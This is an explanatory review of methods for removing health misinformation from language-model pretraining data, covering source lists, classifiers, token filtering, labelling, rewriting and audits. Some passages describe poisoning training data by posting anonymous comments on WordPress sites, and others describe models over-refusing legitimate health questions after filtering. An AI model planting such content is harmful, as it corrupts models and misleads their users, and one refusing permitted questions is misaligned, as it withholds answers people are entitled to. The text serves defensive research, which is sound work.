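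A site's reliability can also change over time. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) used a language model and web searches to check articles from 300 sites, then predicted each site's MBFC factuality rating from the results. Counting all articles equally gave the right rating 90% of the time. Giving less weight to older articles (half for those a year older than the site's latest, a third for those two years older) raised this to 95%. Current ratings therefore mostly reflect current articles. A pretraining corpus may hold pages from many years of a site's history, so a developer who applies this year's list to all of them will misjudge older pages from sites that have improved or declined.

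### Health pages that nobody has rated

The larger problem for medicine is that these lists rate news sites. Many of the health myths in Dolma come from commercial health sites and personal blogs, which the raters did not set out to cover. Lin and colleagues excluded blogspot.com, wordpress.com and medium.com from their analysis because they are not news sites. A single score for any of these domains would mean little anyway, because each hosts many unrelated writers.

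Filtering by source can have little effect on a particular myth. Suppose a fifth of the pages in Dolma that blame vaccines for autism are on rated news sites, and a source list catches nine-tenths of those. The filter would remove 18% of the supporting pages and lower the support ratio from 31% to 27%.

Predicting scores for unrated sites has not solved this. Keßler and colleagues tried to infer a site's rating from its articles and from which other sites people share in the same Telegram chats. Their best model assigned 63% of news sites to the correct one of three classes, compared with 36% for random guessing, but it missed 70 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test. Eldifrawi and colleagues' approach does better and doesn't require a site to have an existing reputation, but someone has to fact-check the site's articles, which gives up the main advantage of filtering by source.

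Loth and colleagues advise treating a site that is missing from their list as unknown, not as reliable. Unknown sites make up most of the web, though, and a developer still has to decide whether to keep them. Keeping them leaves most health myths in the training data. Training only on approved sites, such as health agencies, journals and medical encyclopedias, would remove most of those myths, but it would also remove patient forums and their everyday medical vocabulary. People describe symptoms to a chatbot in roughly the words they would use on a forum, so a model trained only on journals would be worse at understanding them.

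A single score per site also can't show how the site's credibility varies by subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues observe that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on movies, and that no large-scale ratings by subject exist. A newspaper with careful political reporters may still print weak stories about supplements.

### Comments planted on respectable sites

A source list can't stop data poisoning through reader comments, because it rates a comment by the site it appears on. Such comments can be easy to post. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, 85% ran on WordPress, a common program for running websites. They tried three automated posting methods on private copies of WordPress that allowed anonymous comments, and all three worked without a login.

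They propose three defenses based on where in a page text came from or when it appeared, but report no tests of them.

A developer could separate comments from the main text when extracting a page, then either drop them or filter them on their own. A planted comment would then no longer pass the filter just because the rest of the page did. Dropping all comments would be simplest, but it would lose readers' corrections of bad articles. Forums have no main text to separate, since users write all of it.

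The second defense is to flag pages where anyone can post without an account, and include fewer of them in the corpus or examine them more closely. According to Graf and colleagues, fewer than 1% of crawled pages have such comment sections, so little text would be lost. Someone willing to register accounts could get around this defense.

Finally, a developer could compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and flag new comments. This would produce many false alarms, because new comments are normal on any active site. A more informative signal would be similar comments that appear on many unrelated sites at about the same time. The method also needs at least two saved copies of each page and would miss any comment posted before the first copy was saved.

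### When a source list is enough

A list works well when a publisher's whole output is unwanted and stays at known addresses. The Pravda network fits this description because its operators own the sites. A developer can block them all with almost no effort and lose little of value, as long as somebody keeps adding the new ones. Natural News, which has the lowest combined score, is a similar case among sites that carry health claims.

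A source list fails when text has been copied to other sites, as most of the Chinese state-media text in CulturaX had been. It also works poorly for sites with middling scores, where raters disagree most and a cut-off removes a lot of accurate reporting along with the errors. For those sites, a developer can use the score to decide which pages to check first instead of which to delete. An unrated blog post about fluoride has no score, so the filter has to use the text of the post.

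## Filtering by content

A large corpus contains millions of unrated pages like the fluoride post, too many for people to check or for a large language model to process at a reasonable cost. Content filters therefore clear most pages with checks that take little computing power, and use more only on the rest.

### Building the filter

One of the most detailed public accounts of such a filter comes from work on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that know little about subjects such as making viruses more infectious. They pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on filtered and unfiltered text, then compared them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that someone could misuse.

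The first filter was a keyword screen. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. The researchers then dropped terms that didn't point to biological risk on their own or that occurred mainly in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". The 91.58% of pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks.

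The list had about 98% recall, but its precision was 58% on a test set based on papers and 44% on one that also included web pages. A list for health myths would probably clear fewer documents, because words like "vaccine" and "cancer" are common.

The researchers needed labeled examples to train a classifier to sort the documents caught by the keyword list. They had plenty of scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and on general biology, but a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the list had caught. The training set contained 198,184 texts, about a third of them on the unwanted subjects.

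They used these texts to train ModernBERT-Large, a small model that scores text but doesn't generate it. The model handles up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

The filter used a threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed about 5% of the documents in the shorter final stage of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold this low because they were more worried about dangerous text getting through than about losing harmless virology.

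The full run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. Including labeling and classifier training, the filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples, which a developer could reuse for the next corpus.

The researchers also tried deleting everything the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. This removed slightly more of the unwanted knowledge than the two-step filter, but the model did slightly worse on general tests. The classifier's main benefit was therefore keeping harmless text in the training data.

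### What the filtered models lost

In one version of the test, the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model chose correctly 36% of the time and the filtered ones between 24% and 27%, when guessing would give 25%. Filtering barely changed scores on general knowledge and common sense. The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the unwanted material.

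The filtered models could still use information provided in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a language model's help and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this "open-book" test. A model trained without a health myth could likewise repeat it from a search result, as chatbots apparently did with the invented eye disease bixonimania.

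Filtering may also work better on facts than on attitudes. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, so a filter can remove it, while a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document. Health misinformation probably includes both. The dosing schedule for a bleach "cure" is a precise fact, but a general distrust of doctors could come from almost anywhere in the corpus.

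Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six classification methods, testing most of them on documents that language models had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. They instead used a much smaller model, trained on labeled examples, that scored 0.94.

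After filtering, accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, a relative drop of 33%. Scores did not drop significantly on any test of harmless knowledge. The result is encouraging but modest, since even the unfiltered model scored not far above chance.

The same team also tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier. This did not improve the filter, and the resulting model answered the harmful questions slightly better than a model trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Claude had scored well. They also suggest that "harmful" is hard to define in a short set of instructions and easier to learn from examples. Both problems would probably be worse for a filter that targets false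 content.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents in their medicine experiment. One of their sample pages is about growing plants in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter must keep or delete the whole page, but a token filter can remove only the medical words.

Labeling tokens by hand would be very slow, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many respond to one recognizable subject. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had Claude models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, and kept 600 of them.

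A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four standard deviations above their average. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one of the features responded to it at all. This second rule was repeated until no more tokens qualified, so the label can cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

Running this procedure on an entire corpus would cost too much, so they used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a smaller classifier. It looks at the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. Its F1 score was 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.941 for a similar classifier that labeled whole documents. The scores are for different tasks, so the higher one doesn't mean filtering by document works better.

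Rathi and Radford tried two ways to handle the medical tokens. With masking, the model still reads them as context, but training does not teach it to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps sentences intact but may let the model learn some medicine from context. Removal was more effective and, as mentioned in the first section, reduced effective computing power on medical text 7,000-fold. Deleting whole documents reduced it only about 30-fold.

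The filtered models still answered medical questions, but gave bad answers. One generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. Removing a topic can therefore make a model produce more false statements about it, unless the developer also trains it to decline such questions.

The researchers also tested how much labeling errors matter by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. But the filter was only slightly worse when they trained the classifier on rougher labels, giving every token in a sentence or document the same label.

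Token filtering could help with text that mixes false claims and opinions, such as the post in the first section that misstates a death toll while arguing against compulsory vaccination. Experts could label the false sentence, and a token filter could remove it and leave the argument about liberty. But the filter would need to recognize false sentences, which is much harder than recognizing medical ones because medical text has its own vocabulary, while false text mostly uses the same words as true text.

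### Finding the claim and the writer's position

All three experiments used topic filters, which do not check whether a text is true. A truth filter also has to extract the claim, determine whether the text endorses, reports or rebuts it, and then check whether the claim is true.

A forum post might read, "My neighbor swears by magnets for her arthritis. It took six weeks. The trials found nothing, but I've ordered a pair." No single sentence fully states the claim that magnets relieve arthritis, and a filter needs the first sentence to interpret "It took six weeks." The neighbor endorses the claim, the trials contradict it, and the writer seems undecided. A classifier that looks only for "magnets" and "arthritis" would treat this post the same way as an advertisement containing both words.

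Even specialists often disagree about a writer's position on misinformation. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, had two experts in cancer care label 400 posts from cancer forums on Reddit. The experts decided whether each post contained misinformation and, if so, whether the writer accepted, rejected or questioned it, or some combination of these. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.85 on whether misinformation was present but only 0.49 on the writer's position. Nearly half of the misinformation posts that the researchers later found in the full collection both asked for information and gave it, so many writers may not have made up their minds.

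Labeled examples are also scarce. Standard collections for testing search engines record only whether a page is on the right subject, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025). That study took 296 harmful documents from two health collections that do label pages as helpful or harmful, based on medical consensus. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) started with 1,000 hand-labeled Reddit samples, found misinformation in 330, and trained a classifier that flagged 831 more. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues had more than 67,000 examples of the text they wanted to remove.

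The classifier also learns whatever definition the labelers used. The guidelines in *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) put any "false, misleading, or unverified" health claim under a single label. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag an untested remedy along with a disproved one. The restrictive policy in *Alignment Inertia* goes further and instructs the model, "When in doubt, remove." A developer therefore has to choose the verification standard before labeling begins.

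### Checking the claim

One way to check a medical claim is to look it up in a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. Alber and colleagues, who showed that a very small amount of medical misinformation could affect a model, also built such a check. Artsi and colleagues report that the check caught 91.9% of harmful content and that 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

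These figures are good, but they come from screening the answers of finished models, not training text. Those answers were replies to medical prompts, whereas a web page may contain a single medical claim in a long story about a holiday. Precision would also be lower on text where false claims are rarer. If a relationship is missing from the graph, the claim may be false, untested or new.

A developer could instead ask a language model whether each page is accurate. *MedFact* (He, Huang et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct and half containing one error. The best model had an F1 score of 0.71 at detecting texts with errors, and medical professionals averaged 0.75. Neither is far above 0.67, the score a model would get by labeling every text as containing an error. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.67.

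The models' main problem was finding errors in correct texts. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, caught 91% of the faulty texts, but only 55% of the texts it flagged were faulty. Since half the texts were correct, it must have flagged about three quarters of the correct ones. When several copies of the model debated each text, they caught more errors but wrongly flagged even more correct texts. He and colleagues suggest this is because a copy can add to a debate by proposing a new error, but not by agreeing that a text is correct.

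When DeepSeek-R1 received three related reference texts for each passage, its precision rose to 64%, with only a small loss of recall. But these texts came from the same encyclopedia and forums as the test passages, and a developer checking the open web would rarely have such a close match. The model correctly located fewer errors with references from journals and clinical guidelines than with no references, apparently because many of those references were not closely related to the passage.

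The test passages are probably harder to classify than most web text. The researchers left out passages that all seven models on a panel had classified correctly, and models were better at spotting invented misinformation than at spotting errors in encyclopedia articles. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A model's own judgment is some evidence of what is true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models often became more accurate when fine-tuned on model-written text that they had judged factual than when fine-tuned on verified factual text. However, the study did not filter a pretraining corpus, and a model that has learned a health myth will probably fail to filter it out.

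In *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score medical web text. They started with a corpus of 627 billion tokens. In under a day, a simple classifier based on word frequencies selected medical pages totaling about 25 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then scored each of the 11.5 million documents from 1 to 5 on medical relevance, on safety and on "precision and factual detail". About 68% received the top score for factual detail.

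Nobody checked Llama's factual scores. Three clinicians reviewed 60 documents for relevance and safety, but Felipe and colleagues didn't ask them to rate factual detail because it is difficult to rate consistently without reference material. Llama had no reference material either, so its scores may partly reflect how detailed and professional a page sounds. It also failed to flag a few documents that another rater considered unsafe.

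Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, label French medical web pages by specialty, educational quality and the proportion of characters that belong to medical terms, but not by accuracy. Filtering for a high proportion of medical terms improved their models' performance on medical language tasks. But a detailed article recommending chelation for autism could pass this filter, because it would also contain many medical terms.

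### Why most flagged pages may be accurate

The first section showed how precision falls when false pages are rare, and narrowing the corpus to medical text does not solve the problem. Suppose a developer has narrowed a corpus to 1,000,000 medical pages, of which 2%, or 20,000, assert a false claim. A classifier catches 90% of the false pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

right removals = 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000

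wrong removals = 0.05 × 980,000 = 49,000

precision = 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 49,000) = 27%

Nearly three quarters of the removed pages would be accurate, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to accurate pages, which outnumber inaccurate ones 49 to 1. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%.

These numbers are invented, but 2% may be realistic. Pessianzadeh and colleagues ran two classifiers on about 134,000 posts from the cancer forums, and both flagged 1.29%. But the false-alarm rate could easily be higher than 5%. With DeepSeek-R1's error rates from the MedFact test, the filter would remove about 18,000 false pages and more than 730,000 accurate ones. Its precision would be about 2.4%, hardly better than deleting pages at random.

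A second stage can help a great deal. The developer sends only the 67,000 flagged pages to a slower and more careful checker, such as a large language model with access to medical references, and removes a page only if the checker confirms that it is false. Suppose the checker confirms 90% of the false pages. The result then depends on how many of the 49,000 accurate pages it also gets wrong:

| Filter | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Precision | Recall |
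|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 90% |
| With a checker that is wrong about 5% of the accurate pages | 16,200 | 2,450 | 87% | 81% |
| With a checker that is wrong about 40% of the accurate pages | 16,200 | 19,600 | 45% | 81% |

The 5% row is calculated as if the checker's mistakes were independent of the classifier's. This is optimistic, because the flagged pages are the difficult ones. Many will be fact-checks that quote a myth at length, or forum posts whose writers haven't decided what to believe. When one model misclassifies a page, another is more likely to misclassify it too.

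The cancer study offers some evidence of these shared mistakes. Experts labeled 400 posts, 200 of which several language models had agreed were misinformation. The experts found misinformation in only 161 of the 400, so the models must have been wrong together about at least 39 of the 200, or about a fifth.

A developer can reduce these shared mistakes by training the checker on pages that the classifier has flagged, much as O'Brien and colleagues labeled web documents that their keyword list had selected. People would have to supply at least some of the labels, because a language model would pass on its own mistakes. At three minutes a page, reading the 67,000 flagged pages would take one person about 3,350 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A large developer could afford that for a million pages. But a full-sized corpus may contain many times more medical text, so experts could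 read only a sample of the flagged pages, and the checker would have to learn from their decisions.

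## Deleting, labelling, rewriting or answering flagged text

Suppose a checker has confirmed that a page on a commercial health site falsely claims that magnets relieve arthritis. The developer could delete the page, train on it less often than on other pages, or add a label that marks the claim as false. The developer could also have a language model rewrite the page to explain what trials of magnets found, or leave the page unchanged and add new pages that refute the claim.

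### How each treatment changes the support ratio

If a model's answers roughly follow the proportions in its training text, then the more a method of handling flagged text lowers the support ratio, the better it works. The table below starts with 100 documents that take a side on whether vaccines cause autism, split in the proportions that *Diagnosing our datasets* found in Dolma. The table omits labelling because it doesn't change the number of documents on either side.

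| Treatment | Documents for | Documents against | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 69 | 31% |
| Delete 90% of both | 3.1 | 6.9 | 31% |
| Delete 90% of supporters and 30% of refutations | 3.1 | 48.3 | 6% |
| Keep those same documents but use them a quarter as often | 10.1 | 53.5 | 16% |
| Rewrite 90% of supporters as refutations | 3.1 | 96.9 | 3% |
| Add 100 refutations and delete nothing | 31 | 169 | 15.5% |

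Deleting 90% of both the myth and its refutations leaves the myth's share at 31%. A filter that distinguishes the two fairly well lowers that share to 3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 48.3), or 6%, even though it wrongly deletes almost a third of the refutations.

Adding 100 refutations halves the ratio without removing any accurate pages, but somebody has to produce them. Dolma contains about 148,000 documents that take a side on this claim, so doubling that number would take another 148,000 refutations. For this one myth, reducing the ratio to 6% this way would take more than 600,000.

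Using flagged pages less often lowers the ratio less than deleting them does, but accurate pages flagged by mistake still reach the model. This approach probably works worst for claims that few people refute. In Graf and colleagues' experiment with car and drug brands, cutting the planted text tenfold barely reduced the largest base model's bias.

These percentages don't predict what a model will say. The evidence linking the support ratio to a model's beliefs is a weak correlation and the *Layer of Truth* experiment, both from models that are small by current standards. The table is more useful for comparing treatments than for deciding how low the ratio needs to be.

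### Whether a model must meet a myth to rebut it

The main argument against deletion is that a model never trained on a myth may not recognize it. *Diagnosing our datasets* tested models partly with questions that assume a claim is true, in the form "How does X cause Y?" A model trained without the vaccine–autism myth might accept the premise of such a question and invent a mechanism. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, argue that filtering removes particular falsehoods but doesn't teach a model to reject them.

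Most of the evidence comes from studies of toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on corpora filtered for toxicity to different degrees. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated toxic text least often, but they were also the worst at identifying it, even after all the models had been fine-tuned on labeled examples of the task.

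Average scores on general question answering also fell, by 2.7%, when the filter removed 39% of C4. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss of training text may be responsible. That is probably not the whole explanation, because removing the most toxic 5% of the corpus lowered the average by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training text makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. They then tried several corrections, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

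| Correction | Trained on clean text | Trained with 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic before correction, but less toxic than the clean model after every type of correction. Strong steering harmed its general language ability more than it harmed the clean model's. Medium steering, however, lowered its toxicity score to 8.2 while doing about as much harm as strong steering did to the clean model. The benefit shrank when more than 10% of the training text was toxic.

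Li and colleagues attribute this to how a model stores concepts. If toxic text is rare in the training data, the model represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models trained on 4chan posts were also trained on more text overall, which may account for some of the difference.

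The most direct evidence against deletion comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They gave each model safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

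The model trained on unfiltered pages complied 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the one trained only on pages that scored 0, so deletion alone slightly increased compliance. Adding rewritten versions of the mildly and moderately harmful pages lowered the rate to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the most harmful pages reduced it to 25.1%, and articles explaining why such behavior is wrong reduced it to 20.0%.

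Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to see harmful material in a suitable context to learn how to respond to it. But they used an extremely strict filter that dropped every page scoring above 0, which is closer to removing subjects than removing particular statements.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to medical myths. A model can often recognize an insult by its wording, but recognizing a myth takes some knowledge of medicine. A model that has learned how viruses spread and what radio waves do might reject the 5G myth without having seen it before, but none of the three studies tested this. Another difference is that Li and colleagues got their best results with 10% toxic text, whereas the 12 health claims make up only a tiny fraction of Dolma.

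If a filter deletes the pages that support a myth but keeps the refutations, the model can still learn about the myth from the refutations, which usually state it. Dolma would still contain plenty of refutations of the vaccine–autism myth, but very few of magnet therapy. The argument against deletion is therefore strongest for obscure myths and for filters that delete refutations by mistake.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

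Rathi and Radford's result seems to contradict the findings on toxic text. They taught their largest models, including those trained without medical text, to refuse health questions while answering general ones. On new questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the general ones.

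The filtering method strongly affected which questions the models refused. Masking left medical words in the training text as context, and the model trained this way refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did not learn to distinguish health questions from general ones, and refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

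Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily refuse a subject missing entirely from its training data because it only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic text is harder to recognize because it mostly reuses words that the model has seen in harmless sentences. To check this explanation, they tested whether the models' internal activity could be used to tell neurology text from infectious disease text. This worked poorly for the filtered models, although their activity separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model's did.

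A truth filter leaves the model with this harder kind of distinction. The model has seen the myth's words many times in accurate text, so it can't rely on unfamiliar vocabulary to reject the myth. The refusal result is useful to a developer who wants a model to decline every question about a subject, but of little use to one who wants accurate medical answers.

### Labels that a model follows and labels that it ignores

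A label is meant to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. They automatically scored every sentence in the corpus and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker when generating text.

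This cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same study compared labels with other treatments and tested them all on two more problems, leaked personal information and badly formatted code. Deleting low-scoring documents was always the best or second-best way to reduce the unwanted text, but in two of the three tests it reduced general ability more than any other method. Giving low-scoring sentences less weight, which is close to using bad pages less often, helped only slightly and also reduced ability.

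Labels worked better when they were present from the start of training. On personal information, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), while one that got them only in the second half of training scored 0.0018. Maini and colleagues found a larger gap with a warning marker that they scattered through harmful pages. During generation, their software discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The model complied with about 8% of harmful requests when the marker was in pretraining, and about 30% when it was only in fine-tuning.

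Both methods also require a step when the finished model is used, either starting it with a marker or steering it away from one. A developer who releases a model for others to run can't be sure that they will take this step. Korbak and colleagues also found that a determined user could still draw out unwanted text. The models' scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts.

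It is harder to make a label work on a false statement, because the model has to learn that the words after the label are untrue. LessWrong forum user gabeorosan fine-tuned a model on false documents with different introductions. A plain warning, "The document below is false", had little effect, and the model still mostly treated the claims as true. It did so significantly less when the introduction attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert say that it was false.

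The experiment was informal, but the result is plausible. Training rewards the model for predicting every word of the false document, even if a warning comes first. The post's own explanation is that a model better understands framings that resemble its earlier training text. Web pages often quote experts who reject a claim or identify a story as fiction, but they seldom open with a bare statement that everything below is false.

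Raza and colleagues had more success with false claims paired with corrections. They fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, mixed with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers so that the false claims made up 5% of the examples. On average, the models rejected 76.0% of new false claims after fine-tuning, up from 45.8%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%.

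The two results may differ because of what each model learned to write. gabeorosan's model trained on the false documents, while Raza and colleagues' method trains a model to respond to false claims with corrections. A developer could try the same thing in pretraining, though neither study tested it, by masking the loss on a page's false sentences so that the model reads them but learns to predict only the text that refutes them.

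Raza and colleagues tested whether the models rejected 200 claims, all of them false, so a model that had only become more inclined to say "no" would also have scored better. The gain on TruthfulQA suggests that the models learned more than that, but a fairer test would include true claims that sound surprising. The researchers warn that a model trained this way might refuse legitimate questions about vaccines.

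The corrections also carried over only partly to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. In one of the four models, raising the share of false claims from 5% to 20% increased rejections from 79% to 85% but lowered a general knowledge score from 57.9 to 55.2.

Part of the aim is to teach models the wording typical of misinformation. Raza and colleagues list phrases such as "some experts believe" and "while most scientists say X, others argue Y", which also appear in honest accounts of contested claims. A model that learned to associate these phrases with misinformation might reject a fair description of the evidence on wine and heart disease, or the cautious sentence about magnesium and sleep from the section on verification standards. The researchers recommend using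 only clearly discredited claims, with extra human oversight for contested ones.

Labels also reproduce the filter's mistakes. In the previous section's example, nearly three quarters of the pages the classifier flagged were accurate. If the developer put a "bad" marker on every flagged page, the model would learn that most text after the marker is accurate. The marker would then be a poor guide to what is false, and it might make the model less likely to repeat the accurate information.

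### Rewriting pages and adding refutations

Rewriting avoids the problem of ignored labels if the new text never asserts the claim. Maini and colleagues told their rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make every sentence safe when read on its own. For a health myth, that would rule out "Magnets relieve arthritis. This is false." "Trials found that magnets do not relieve arthritis" would pass, because the denial is in the same sentence as the claim.

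However, rewriting can remove useful information. One page in Maini and colleagues' data describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Their rewriting model turned the page into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism and kindness. The excerpt of this conversation in the paper leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade. Rewriting a medical page could similarly remove a dose or a side effect.

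Rewriting may also leave the myth in place, as ordinary paraphrasing often did in the poisoning study. If the rewriting model kept the claim in half of the supporting documents it processed, the ratio in the table would fall to about 17% instead of 3%. Rewriting to correct a page is different from paraphrasing it, but the model can correct a page reliably only if it knows the right answer or receives it with the page.

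O'Brien and colleagues used rewriting for the opposite purpose, to make models know less about dangerous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers with false information and added the results late in training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the false papers still familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess answers in a multiple-choice test. They also suspect that changing each paper separately produced errors too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief. If so, separately written corrections of a myth may have the same weakness, and a developer should make sure they all give the same explanation.

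Adding new text is the easiest treatment to fit into an existing pipeline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the training data improved models' behavior with only a marginal effect on general abilities, and the approach did not obviously require filtering the rest of the data. Because the study was about behavior, it doesn't show that synthetic refutations would change what a model has learned about fluoride or magnets.

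Adding text can also favor one side of a dispute as effectively as deleting it. If 31 documents say that a daily glass of wine protects the heart and 69 say that it doesn't, 100 new documents against wine would halve the support ratio, as they did for the vaccine myth. For contested claims, attributing each view to its source is safer, as in "Cochrane reviewers concluded in 2019 that the drugs may reduce the risk". That sentence stays accurate if the reviewers later change their minds, and it resembles the expert attributions that worked better than plain warnings in gabeorosan's test.

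## Testing whether the filter worked

A filter may flag the wrong pages, or it may flag the right ones without changing the model's answers. To check for both problems, the developer can read a sample of the removed pages, then train matched models with and without the filter and compare their answers. Reading the sample should come first because it takes little effort and can expose mistakes before anyone pretrains a model.

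### Auditing the removals

Reviewers read a random sample of the removed documents and judge whether each removal was right under the chosen verification standard. If p is the share of wrong removals and n is the number of documents in the sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so it is safest to plan for that value. A margin of 3 percentage points then requires:

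n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,067 documents

An audit needs a sample of about the same size whether the filter removed a hundred thousand pages or a hundred million. If three reviewers with differing views each spend three minutes on every sampled document, the audit takes about 160 hours, or four weeks of work for one person.

The 3-point margin applies only to the overall error rate. If 100 of the 1,067 documents are about vaccines, the margin for vaccines is about 10 points. A developer who wants to report errors by subject and viewpoint therefore has to draw a separate sample for each group.

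A filter can have the same error rate on both sides of a question and still remove far more sound pages from one side. Suppose it removes 10,000 pages that say wine protects the heart and 1,000 that say it doesn't, and 20% of the removals on each side are wrong. The audit would show equal error rates, although the first side lost 2,000 sound pages and the second lost 200. The audit should also report the share of each side's sound pages that the filter removed.

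Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that, before testing a model, hospitals set a limit on the gap they will accept between patient groups, and that they delay deployment if the model exceeds it. A developer could set a similar limit on the gap between viewpoints. Without one, the developer may be tempted to decide after seeing the results that the gap is small enough.

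Reviewers also need narrow questions. Tian and Rizoiu had two people label 240 model answers about the Australian bushfires without knowing which model wrote them. The labelers agreed on all 240 about whether an answer said that police had arrested people for arson, but on only 126 about whether it responded to the question. Asking "Does this page assert that magnets relieve arthritis?" should work better than asking "Is this page misleading?" If reviewers with different politics still disagree, the developer should report the split, since it may mean the claim is contested.

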